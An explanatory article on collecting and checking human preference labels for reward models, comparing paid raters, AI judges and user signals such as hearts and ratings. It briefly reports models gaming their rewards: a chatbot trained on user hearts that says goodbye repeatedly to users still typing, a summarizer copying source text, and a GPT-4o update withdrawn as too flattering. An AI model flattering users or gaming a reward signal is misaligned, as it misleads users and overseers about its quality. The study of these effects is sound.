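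A reviewer who sees the first rater's choice may go along with it, much as people followed AI suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Asking a second rater to label the comparison without seeing the first label avoids this. If the two labels conflict, someone has to resolve the disagreement, which is called adjudication.

The simplest adjudicator is a third rater. If every rater is right 83% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first two will disagree on 28% of comparisons. Buying a third label only for those gives the same verdicts as buying three labels for every comparison, at an average of 2.28 labels each. The verdicts are right 96% of the time when the first two raters agree, but only 83% of the time when the third rater has to decide. Conflicts over facts should therefore go to someone with more knowledge or more time.

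Disagreements are also useful for training raters. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters cases where they had disagreed, held office hours, and sometimes discussed these cases with individual raters on video calls.

### Scoring individual raters

A rater's score on gold tasks is imprecise if the test is short. The table shows how often a rater would fail a test with a 75% pass mark.

| Rater's true accuracy | Scores below 15 out of 20 | Scores below 75 out of 100 |
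|---|---|---|
| 83% | 11% of tests | 1.5% of tests |
| 65% | 75% of tests | 98% of tests |

With 20 tasks, the vendor would lose about one in nine good raters and keep a quarter of the poor ones. If it gave a new 20-task test every week and dismissed anyone who failed once, it would lose half of its 83% raters within six weeks. Pooling the results over several weeks is fairer and needs no extra gold tasks. At the hypothetical price of $4.50 per comparison, 100 gold tasks cost $450 per rater.

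Raters also use confidence scales differently. In the 2020 summarization project, raters used a nine-point scale to record how sure they were that one summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues compared each rater's choices with their own and calculated how confident that rater had to be for the two to agree 80% of the time. They chose between reward models using only the labels above each rater's threshold, which were cleaner, but did not discard any training data.

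Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by removing the raters with the poorest agreement. The earlier formula for the value of a dataset, number of labels × (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that a label is right, suggests why. Suppose 9,000 labels come from raters who are right 83% of the time and 1,000 from raters who are right 65% of the time. All 10,000 labels together are worth about 3,890, and the 9,000 alone are worth about 3,920. If the 1,000 labels came from people clicking at random, removing them would raise the value from about 3,530 to 3,920. A vendor should therefore catch people who don't read the responses, but a developer gains little by removing raters who are merely below average.

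### Testing for drift

Raters' standards can change as they get used to a task or as new people join. A developer may have trouble noticing this because the responses are changing too. If raters choose the longer response more often in week five than in week one, they may have become less careful, or the model's long responses may have improved.

Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by repeating one kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from the same early model and one written by a person. Since neither source changed, a shift in how often raters chose the model's summary would suggest that the raters had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant.

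A small test of this kind will miss gradual changes, because with 200 repeated comparisons in a batch, the share has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The test also can't detect a drift that affects only responses unlike those in the repeated comparisons, such as growing tolerance for a fault the early model never had. Scale watched for sudden changes with a system that raised an alert if the agreement rate, labels per hour or average time per task moved outside the expected range.

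### One label or three

Buying more than one label for each comparison reduces mistakes but leaves less money for new comparisons. That is why most comparisons for InstructGPT and the 2020 summarization project had only one label.

Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 judgments from raters who are right 83% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| Use of 30,000 judgments | Comparisons | Correct labels | Value for training |
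|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 30,000 | 83% | 13,100 |
| Two labels each, and a third if they conflict | 13,100 | 92% | 9,400 |
| Three labels each, majority vote | 10,000 | 92% | 7,200 |

The last column uses the formula above. Single labels do much better, because training a reward model on many similar comparisons can average out the mistakes. Under this formula, a majority vote of three uses three labels but is worth only 1.64 single labels at 83% accuracy, and never more than 2.25, however inaccurate the raters are.

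Repeat labels become worthwhile when new comparisons are scarce or expensive. A developer with only 10,000 suitable prompts would get a value of about 4,400 from one label per prompt and 7,200 from three. Two extra labels also add little to the cost if a specialist spends an hour writing a prompt and other people need only a few minutes to judge the responses.

Multiple labels per comparison also matter more for test data. A reward model that always identified the better response would score only 83% on a test with single labels, and 92% on one with majority labels. A developer choosing between two reward models needs the more accurate test. When Ziegler and colleagues compared finished models, they used the majority choice of three raters. Meta also used three raters per comparison in its final evaluations of Llama 2. In earlier experiments, using five hadn't significantly changed the results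 or how often the raters agreed.

### Weak and contested labels

Some labels are weak because the rater saw little difference between the responses. Others are contested because raters chose different responses. Developers usually drop these labels, give them less weight, or keep the split between raters as information.

Dropping comparisons is the easiest option, and Anthropic dropped those with the weakest preferences when it measured how often its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences about several media as well as text, used a small group of PhD students to label its data. It discarded 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree on the better output. A test built this way contains few close comparisons, so a reward model will probably score higher on it than on ordinary comparisons.

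Developers sometimes discard labels they disagree with. For Llama 2, raters judging safety also recorded whether each response was safe. Meta excluded every comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. The reward model therefore learned nothing from any such preferences. In Coyne's terms, the raters were standing in for Meta, so Meta could treat those labels as mistakes.

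Meta used weighting for its helpfulness labels. The reward model learned to give clearer winners a bigger lead. The standard Bradley-Terry training formula became

−log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser − m)

where the margin m depends on how much better the rater found the winning response. If the winner already leads by 1, an ordinary label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27. With a margin of 1, the strength is 0.50, and with a margin of 3 it is 0.88. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model predicted the rater's choice.

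| Rater's verdict | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

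The gains are small, about half a percentage point overall. Meta cared most about accuracy on clearly different responses, where the gain was largest. But the margins also pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. With margins, a score difference of 1 also no longer means that 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring response.

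Accuracy stays close to 50% for the weakest labels, regardless of the margin. Either the reward model fails to detect differences that the raters noticed, or the raters were guessing. The test can't show which, because it counts the rater's choice as correct.

The third option is to keep the split. If raters favor a response by 3 to 2, the developer can train on all five labels, so that the reward model learns a 60% preference and a score gap of about 0.41. A majority vote would turn the same split into a single win. If 60% of people prefer the response, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time, so training on majority votes exaggerates the preference and widens the gap to about 0.77.

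### Minority views

Some researchers object that filtering for agreement removes minority views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social and demographic groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies labels on the boundary between hateful and offensive posts. It suggests that averaging such judgments makes models overconfident where they have least reason to be confident, because it presents a value judgment as fact. Its experiments used one dataset and one kind of model, which classified posts. The paper calls it a hypothesis that the same problem affects reward models.

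One reply is that dissent is often just a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* accepts that a 2–1 split may mean only that one person misread the post. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people scored the same response very differently on different occasions, so a dissenting label may not reflect a settled view.

If 17% of labels favor the response that most people reject, a majority vote of three cuts that share to 8%. This removes more than half of the errors if those labels are slips, but more than half of the dissenters' influence if the labels reflect different values. To find out which it is, the developer could show the dissenters the same comparisons again, or check whether people who dissent on similar comparisons have something in common, such as a language or religion.

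A developer can also filter in the opposite direction. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for minority groups. It discards the labels from each group that a general reward model already predicts, on the theory that the remaining labels reflect what is distinctive about the group. This leaves about a third to a half of the data.

The filter can also keep mistaken labels, because they too can disagree with the general model. Suppose a group differs from the majority on 200 of 1,000 comparisons, its raters are right about their own group's preference 83% of the time, and the general model always predicts the majority's choice. The filter keeps 302 labels, of which 166 reflect a real difference and 136, or 45%, are mistakes. Labeling the kept comparisons a second time would remove many of the mistakes at a modest cost.

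Keeping every rater's labels doesn't guarantee that a model will learn everyone's views equally well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict individual raters' opinions of texts. The models were more accurate for raters who agreed with other people, and more labels from a given rater didn't help significantly. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show why raters who disagree with others are harder to predict. They may have unusual opinions, or they may be inconsistent and therefore hard for any model to predict.

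### Separate raters for evaluation

A developer that uses the same raters to train and evaluate a model will probably overestimate how good the model is. Training teaches the model to please those raters, including in ways the developer didn't intend, and the raters then give it higher scores in the evaluation for doing so.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that labeled its training data, because the evaluation shows only that the model has learned what its raters reward. For example, Scale's raters preferred summaries from OpenAI's 2019 summarizer to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the same raters preferred the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles. The model had learned to copy text from the source, which the raters favored.

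Ouyang and colleagues also had the unscreened raters, who had labeled none of the training data, judge the finished InstructGPT models. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the researchers hadn't used in training. These raters preferred every version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, much as the original raters had, so the models hadn't just learned the quirks of the few dozen people who labeled the training data.

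This was still a limited check, since both groups came from the same vendors. People with similar backgrounds and instructions may share a bias toward confident or long answers. Changing the raters also doesn't change the developer's standards. Meta acknowledged that its safety comparisons probably favored Llama 2's chat models, because the raters applied content standards that suited those models. A stronger evaluation would use raters from another vendor and have experts verify the facts in a sample of responses.

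### AI judges

An AI judge costs so little that a developer can have it assess every comparison in an order. Researchers usually measure how well its verdicts match people's to decide how far to trust it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots support people's ability to shape their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 model scored each response out of 10 and deducted points for specific faults. A chatbot lost 7 points, for instance, if it gave the final answer to a student who had asked only for guidance. The researchers then recruited 468 people through Prolific to assess 900 of the responses, with an average of 5.2 people per response.

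| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| AI judge with the average human score | 0.583 |
| Each person with the average of the other people | 0.320 |
| Pairs of AI judges with each other | 0.718 to 0.797 |

The judge's scores were closer to the average human score than individual people's scores were. This is good evidence that the judge was more consistent than a typical crowdworker, and it supports using a judge when a developer would otherwise buy one hurried label per response.

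Matching the raters' average closely doesn't show that the judge was right. Averaging removes people's individual slips but leaves the mistakes they share, and a judge with the same weaknesses will match the average very well. In the misleading comparisons described earlier, each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the polished false answer. A judge that chose the false answer every time would look better than a fourth rater, because it would match the majority of three raters 97% of the time and the fourth rater would match that majority only 88% of the time.

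Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers aren't a source of ground truth on this subject. In cases where the judge and the crowdworkers disagreed, the researchers tended to agree with the judge, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. The researchers' agreement with the judge is some evidence in its favor, but they had also designed the scoring criteria it applied. They recommend studies with experts, such as asking teachers to assess how well a chatbot encourages learning.

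High agreement among several AI judges is also weak evidence that their labels are correct. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four judges to assess answers to legal questions and found that changing the judge made little difference to the resulting preference pairs. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the source documents supported an answer. But they labeled 86% of answers as fully supported, so they would have agreed on about three-quarters of them by chance. Calculated from the reported shares, their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.35 to 0.38. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a lawyer would reach the same conclusion.

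AI judges may also be least reliable where a developer most needs help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, found that AI judges' scores generally matched average human scores less closely on the responses people disagreed about most. The average may not represent anyone's opinion of those responses well.

A safer use for an AI judge is to identify which human labels to recheck. Suppose raters are right 83% of the time, a judge is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In an order of 10,000 labels, they will disagree on about 2,690, including 1,445 of the raters' 1,700 mistakes. The developer can then send only the disagreements to an adjudicator. If the judge shares the raters' weaknesses, however, the worst mistakes will be among the labels where it matches the raters, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of those.

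Some developers let models change the labels directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that combines two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When a single older reward model made the decisions, they agreed with only 69% and 57%, so that model's reversals were slightly better than chance. The paper presents the higher figures as evidence that the system reduces systematic errors, but people who share a bias with the reward models would also agree with its reversals. Before letting a model reverse raters' labels, a developer can test it on gold tasks with independently verified answers, including some in which the wrong response is longer and sounds more confident.

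## Why raters' choices differ from users' satisfaction

A label can pass gold tasks, second reviews and agreement checks and still favor a response that the user didn't want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT's raters could misread prompts they hadn't written and couldn't see where customers would use the responses. The customers' prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, not from finished products. A rater looking at a request for a product description couldn't tell whether the customer had a real shop or was testing the model.

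### Causes of the gap

Users often leave out the detail that matters most. Say a nurse asks a chatbot to describe her experience, planning to paste the answer into a job application that cuts off text after 100 words. She doesn't mention the limit. A rater who thinks the nurse wants a thorough answer chooses a 250-word one over a 90-word one, and the nurse has to shorten the longer answer herself.

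Vague guidelines add to the guesswork. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a user complains that the landlord won't fix the heating, those raters could choose three different responses. Showing each rater the same comparison again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would probably make the same choice.

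Even when the request is clear, the rater may not know the user's situation. A driver asks a voice assistant how to change a tire, and the rater, reading on a large screen, prefers the response with a table and a link to a diagram. The driver, listening through the car's speakers, can't use either. The developer can tell raters that the product is a voice assistant, but can't tell them each user's circumstances, such as whether this driver is standing in the rain.

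Raters also have little to lose from a bad answer. A tenant who asks whether she can legally withhold rent could lose her home if the response is wrong, so she has a strong reason to look up the law it cites. A rater earns the same whichever response they choose and may get no pay for time spent checking.

Some faults in a response appear only after someone uses it. A bread recipe can read well and still produce a flat loaf, but the rater judges it before anyone bakes it. The user's next message can also change how good a response seems. *Beyond Turing* (2019) describes a test in which four researchers scored how satisfied users would be with a dialogue system's messages. The researchers agreed much more closely when they could see the user's reply, and without it they sometimes scored a message too high or too low. The test was small, with 30 examples from each of four datasets, and agreement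 may have risen simply because everyone relied on the same clue.

Raters and users may have different tastes. A 14-year-old who asks why the sky is blue may want two plain sentences, while a rater with a master's degree prefers a paragraph on how scattering depends on wavelength. Neither OpenAI's raters nor its customers were representative of the public. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward people those employees knew.

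These causes need different remedies. Recruiting raters who resemble the users would help the 14-year-old but not the nurse, because a rater of her age and profession still wouldn't know about the 100-word limit.

### What a wrong guess does to the labels

Suppose a rater correctly guesses what the user wanted on 85% of prompts. When the guess is right, the rater picks the response the user would prefer 83% of the time, the same accuracy as in earlier examples. When the guess is wrong, the rater's choice matches the user's half the time, by chance. The rater then agrees with the user on 78% of comparisons (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.5).

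Suppose the wording of some prompts leads all the raters to make the same wrong guess about what the user wants. They still apply the same standard, so two of them agree 72% of the time on those prompts, just as they do on the rest. The developer sees the same agreement rate as if every rater had understood every prompt.

Hiring more raters helps only up to a point. The table shows how often a majority vote would match the user.

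| Raters per comparison | Raters understand every prompt | Raters misread 15%, then match the user by chance | Raters misread 15%, then tend to choose the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 78% | 73% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 92.5% | 85% |

The last column fits the nurse's case better, because raters who think she wants completeness will usually choose the longer answer. But if raters misread prompts in different ways, they disagree more often, and a second label can reveal the problem.

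Search engine companies have faced the same difficulty when paying people to label which web pages are relevant to someone else's search. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, gives the example of people who search for a site they want to visit. If the labelers don't recognize such searches, their labels won't reward a search engine for finding the site, and more labels from the same people won't correct this.

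### When raters supply the prompts

Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what the user wanted, such as an answer under 100 words. But somebody paid to start a conversation may ask for help with a job application they will never send. They won't find out whether the form accepts the text or whether the employer replies, so they judge the response without a real need for it or any experience of using it.

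*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) describes a Google study that came closer to real use. Google asked paid assessors in the United States to pick searches they had made for personal reasons from their own Google history, which produced 23,530 searches. The assessors then compared two lists of ten results, sometimes for their own searches and sometimes for other people's. The screen did not show which searches were their own.

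In five tests, the researchers made one of two lists worse, so that the other was better on average. They calculated how many assessors they would need to show which list was better, both when the assessors were the people who had made the searches and when they were other people.

| How the researchers made the worse list | Searchers needed | Other assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Used results 42–50 where the better list had 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
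| Swapped two high results with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Moved results 11 and 12 up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Put result 21 in fifth place in an already weak list | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Removed one word from the search | 24 | 43 |

The original searchers favored the better list more strongly in all five tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Their average score was at most 0.049 higher on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse list) to 1 (always choosing the better one). Even a difference this small can save a lot of labeling when the two lists are hard to tell apart.

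Part of the searchers' advantage could come from recognizing results they had seen before. The first test largely avoids this problem, because both lists differed from Google's original results in every place except the top one. The searchers still did significantly better in that test.

A sixth test used a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary assessors had judged it fairly negatively, while measurements of live traffic were much closer to neutral. The original searchers also rated it roughly neutral, which suggests that their ratings represented Google's users better than the assessors' did. Google didn't describe the change or publish the traffic data, so outsiders can't check this result.

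However, a study by Voorhees of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, found that using labels from people who hadn't written the topics made little difference to how search systems compared with one another (cited in Chouldechova and Mease). Many individual labels can be wrong without changing which system ranks higher, as long as the errors don't favor one system. A preference for long answers would favor one chatbot if it wrote longer answers than the other.

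A developer could copy Google's method by asking raters for real questions from their own chatbot histories, but the sample would still differ from ordinary use. Google's assessors submitted searches with about half the usual rate of spelling errors, and Google encouraged them to leave out anything highly personal or confidential. The same request to chatbot raters would probably exclude many questions about health, money and relationships.

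Collecting a short explanation with each prompt may be easier. TREC's searches come with a description of what the person wanted and which documents count as relevant. For "hubble telescope achievements", the description excludes pages that discuss only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. If the nurse had added that her answer had to fit in a 100-word box, the rater could have chosen correctly.

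### Users' ratings compared with outsiders'

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) compared users' and raters' ratings of the same conversations. For 45 days, 51 people at a Chinese university brought their own questions to an online chat service. Another 25 people imitated an AI system, searching the web to answer them. Afterward, the users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4.

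Groups of three outsiders then rated conversations from the user's point of view. When they disagreed, they reconsidered their ratings alone, then looked at one another's ratings, and finally discussed the case. The table gives the outsiders' Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more people. The last column covers pairs of conversations that the user had rated differently, and shows how often the outsiders preferred the same one as the user.

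| Stage | Agreement among outsiders (kappa) | Same grade as the user | Same preference as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 77% |
| After reconsidering alone | 0.18 | 31% | 72% |
| After seeing one another's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 74% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 72% |

Discussion brought the outsiders into almost perfect agreement, but their match with the users' preferences fell by 5 points under one way of combining the ratings and stayed at 71% under another. The outsiders had learned one another's opinions but had no new information about what the users wanted.

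The third column overstates the mismatch, because outsiders and users often differed only over whether the user was satisfied or very satisfied. When Chu and colleagues combined those two grades, outsiders matched users on 62% to 66% of conversations. The reported shares are all multiples of 1/159, so this comparison probably covered 159 conversations, which gives a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points.

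In 33 conversations, the outsiders' rating and the user's differed by at least two grades, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of those users found the responses too short and three found them too long. Two complained that the other person took too long to reply, which somebody reading the finished conversation can easily overlook. Eight gave no reason. Users' ratings can be unreliable too, since one user criticized a conversation for much the same reasons as the outsiders but still gave it a high grade.

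These conversations involved people imitating AI, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. An earlier test used an automated system but gave its eight users tasks to complete. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports that outsiders' ratings of single responses correlated at 0.94 with one another and 0.76 with the users' ratings. When both groups rated the conversation so far, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.32. Developers therefore can't assume that raters who judge single responses well can also judge users' satisfaction with a whole conversation.

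Training seems to narrow the gap. Thomas and colleagues compared several groups of labelers with people who had labeled results for their own searches. Lightly trained crowdworkers matched the searchers least well, and more closely supervised raters did better. A language model did best, after the researchers chose its instructions for agreement with the searchers. Small changes to the wording had unpredictable effects, so Microsoft still needed searchers' labels to test each version.

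Unlike the discussions in the Chinese study, such training gives labelers information that came from users. Microsoft describes learning about searchers through interviews, direct feedback and clicks, then using what it learns to find and correct labelers' mistakes.

### Recent studies of outside raters

Much of the work on this question from 2025 and 2026 has no ratings from real users. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues asked 124 crowdworkers to judge conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Raters had to imagine being the person who wanted a film.

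After allowing for people who gave high or low scores to everything, the researchers estimated the reliability of one person's satisfaction rating at 0.30, meaning that differences between conversations explained only 30% of the variation in scores. The reliability was 0.12 for ratings of how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. The people who had asked for films didn't supply ratings for comparison, so we can't tell from this study whether even a stable average matched their satisfaction.

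Müller and colleagues also found that ratings of many of the 18 qualities they asked about rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system clustered closely, which suggests that raters had a single overall impression. A developer that adds a question about the user's satisfaction to its form may only collect the rater's general opinion again.

Outsiders also have trouble reading emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's labels for the emotions in their own posts with labels from human annotators and language models. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45. The study did not cover chatbot conversations, but a rater judging a response to someone in distress also has to guess how that person feels.

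In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. They agreed with each other 47% of the time, or 65% when neither called it a tie. They agreed with AI judges more often, at 59% overall and 76% without ties. The study didn't compare people's guesses with users' own judgments, so the higher agreement with AI judges may reflect impressions that people and AI judges share as outsiders.

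*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. A language model plays the user and has a full description of the user's needs. Two human annotators saw the conversation, the final answer and a list of open browser tabs, but not the original task. They agreed more with an outside AI judge than with the simulated user, yet the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failures. A developer who chose between the two by their agreement with human raters would therefore have picked the one that was worse at identifying success. Simulated users may differ from real people, but here the researchers knew exactly what information the annotators lacked.

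### Public votes and expert judgments

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, provides a more direct test with real people. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees responses from two models and can continue the conversation before voting for model A, model B, a tie or "both bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

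*Chatbot Arena* (2024) had graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, whom it calls experts, re-judge 160 of these comparisons. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and had to check facts carefully with a search engine and other sources. They took 3 to 5 minutes per comparison on average.

| People compared | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
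|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

*Chatbot Arena* attributes the gap between voters and experts mostly to voters' mistakes and to factual errors they overlooked. The experts favored GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three models, more often than the voters did, which fits this explanation. Against Llama 2, it won 81% of the time with voters and 87% to 89% with experts.

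But the experts hadn't written the prompts either. If the nurse had voted for a 90-word answer and an expert had chosen the 250-word one, the comparison would count against her even though she knew what she needed. The paper doesn't report how many disagreements came from factual errors and how many from differences like this. The gap also isn't consistent, since in the second match-up the voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. With 160 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points.

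A similar test for conversations about images gave a smaller gap. *VisionArena* (2024) reports that users agreed with PhD students on 72% of comparisons without ties, while the students agreed with one another on 77%. The test covered only 100 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both papers use their results to argue that public votes are reliable. In the same results, careful outsiders chose the same response as the person who wrote the prompt around three-quarters of the time. That is close to the 78% in the earlier example, but it doesn't confirm the example's assumptions about why the two groups' choices differ.

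Arena's voters are also an unusual group of users. The researchers expect them to be mainly hobbyists and other researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Someone testing models with a trick question may care less about the answer than a tenant asking about a possible eviction.

### The case for paid judgment

Users know best whether a response met their need, but they can be satisfied with a response that is wrong. A law student may be happy with an essay that cites a court case supporting its argument, and only later learn from a professor that the case doesn't exist. A paid rater can look up the case before the developer trains on the response.

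Raters have this advantage only if they have time to check facts and use it. The Chatbot Arena experts had explicit instructions to check facts. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues could also look things up, yet they missed most of the errors in confident-sounding responses. A rater who chooses by tone lacks both the user's knowledge of what they need and an expert's knowledge of the facts.

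Raters can also consider people who never see the conversation. A user who asks for a threatening letter and gets an effective one will probably be satisfied, but the letter's recipient doesn't rate the chatbot. A developer can write a policy against such letters and have raters apply it to every response. Users can't do this, since each of them judges by their own standard and usually sees only their own conversations.

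A response can please a user and still harm them. Suppose a user writes that a friend who canceled dinner must secretly despise them. A response that agrees may feel supportive, while one that suggests asking the friend may feel cold. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tries to separate comfort from this kind of agreement. It scores whether a response takes the user's side morally, endorses their interpretation of events and intensifies their emotions. In one part of the study, two AI judges found mostly the same patterns, but their scores alone can't show whether any response helped or hurt someone.

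With suitable guidelines, raters could mark down a flattering response that a user might have given a thumbs up. Developers have reason to want this check, since OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 that made the model too flattering.

Raters can misjudge harm for the same reasons that they misjudge satisfaction. A novelist who asks for a cruel argument between two characters may look to a rater like someone planning to send an abusive message. When a user says that a friend has canceled every dinner for a year, the friend may be ending the friendship, but a rater who sees one message and follows a rule against agreeing with accusations could penalize the more honest response for saying so.

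Recording why a rater rejects a response helps the developer decide whether to follow the rater or the user. If the rater finds a dangerous dose in a medical answer that the user liked, the developer should follow the rater. But if a nurse is satisfied with a 90-word answer and the rater rejects it only because it seems too short, the nurse's judgment should count.

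## Testing contractor labels against feedback from users

To find out whether raters choose what users want, a developer has to compare the raters' labels with evidence from users. This evidence, called user signals, includes thumbs up and down, complaints, rephrased requests and return visits. Each signal measures something different and leaves some users out.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
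|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, hearts and star ratings | A first reaction to one response | Most people, who never click, and anyone who discovers a mistake later |
| Written complaints and corrections | What the user thought was wrong | People who give up silently or don't notice the mistake |
| Rephrased requests and retries | Whether the first response fell short | People who fix the response themselves |
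| Return visits | Whether people keep using the product | Why they came back, which could be habit or dependence |

Developers often compare these signals in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to separate groups of users. If the developer assigns users at random, a difference in behavior between the groups probably comes from the model. The test can't detect effects that the developer doesn't measure or that appear after the test ends.

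Users rarely click feedback buttons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Ratings can also be too generous to be useful. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that 84% of ratings on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, were the maximum four stars.

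Suppose 10,000 people read a response and 80% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied people click thumbs up and 5% of the others click thumbs down, the developer receives 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, so most of the feedback is negative even though most people are satisfied. The totals can also change when satisfaction doesn't, for example if a more cheerful tone makes satisfied users more likely to click.

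Follow-up messages contain more detail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled the users' messages in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the previous response, though praise was rare. About two-thirds of the conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had already marked for feedback, so the true share of messages with feedback is probably lower.

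Complaints are hard to count automatically. In complete conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### Training on user signals

In an early use of these signals at Chai, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting, accept a response without asking for another version, or both. The chatbot, based on a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote four responses to each message, and the reward model picked the one to show. Chai then followed groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares them with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

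| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a developer can't assume that one measure of engagement predicts another. User signals also depend on things a rater never sees. For example, adding one second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%. The paper still has placeholders in place of a few results, and it doesn't report whether the extra time on the app benefited users.

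Meta used heart reactions from users as a reward for its chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response would get a heart, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, along with separate helpfulness and safety reward models trained on annotators' labels.

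| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sounded more cheerful.

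With the 28% increase, users gave about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The evidence for the smaller increase is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, but the calculation treats every message as independent, although one person can send many. An interval that accounted for this would be wider and might include zero.

The heart model was more useful for predicting how users would react. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones. A developer could use a model like this to check whether people will enjoy a new version, and rely on raters and experts to check whether it is accurate and safe.

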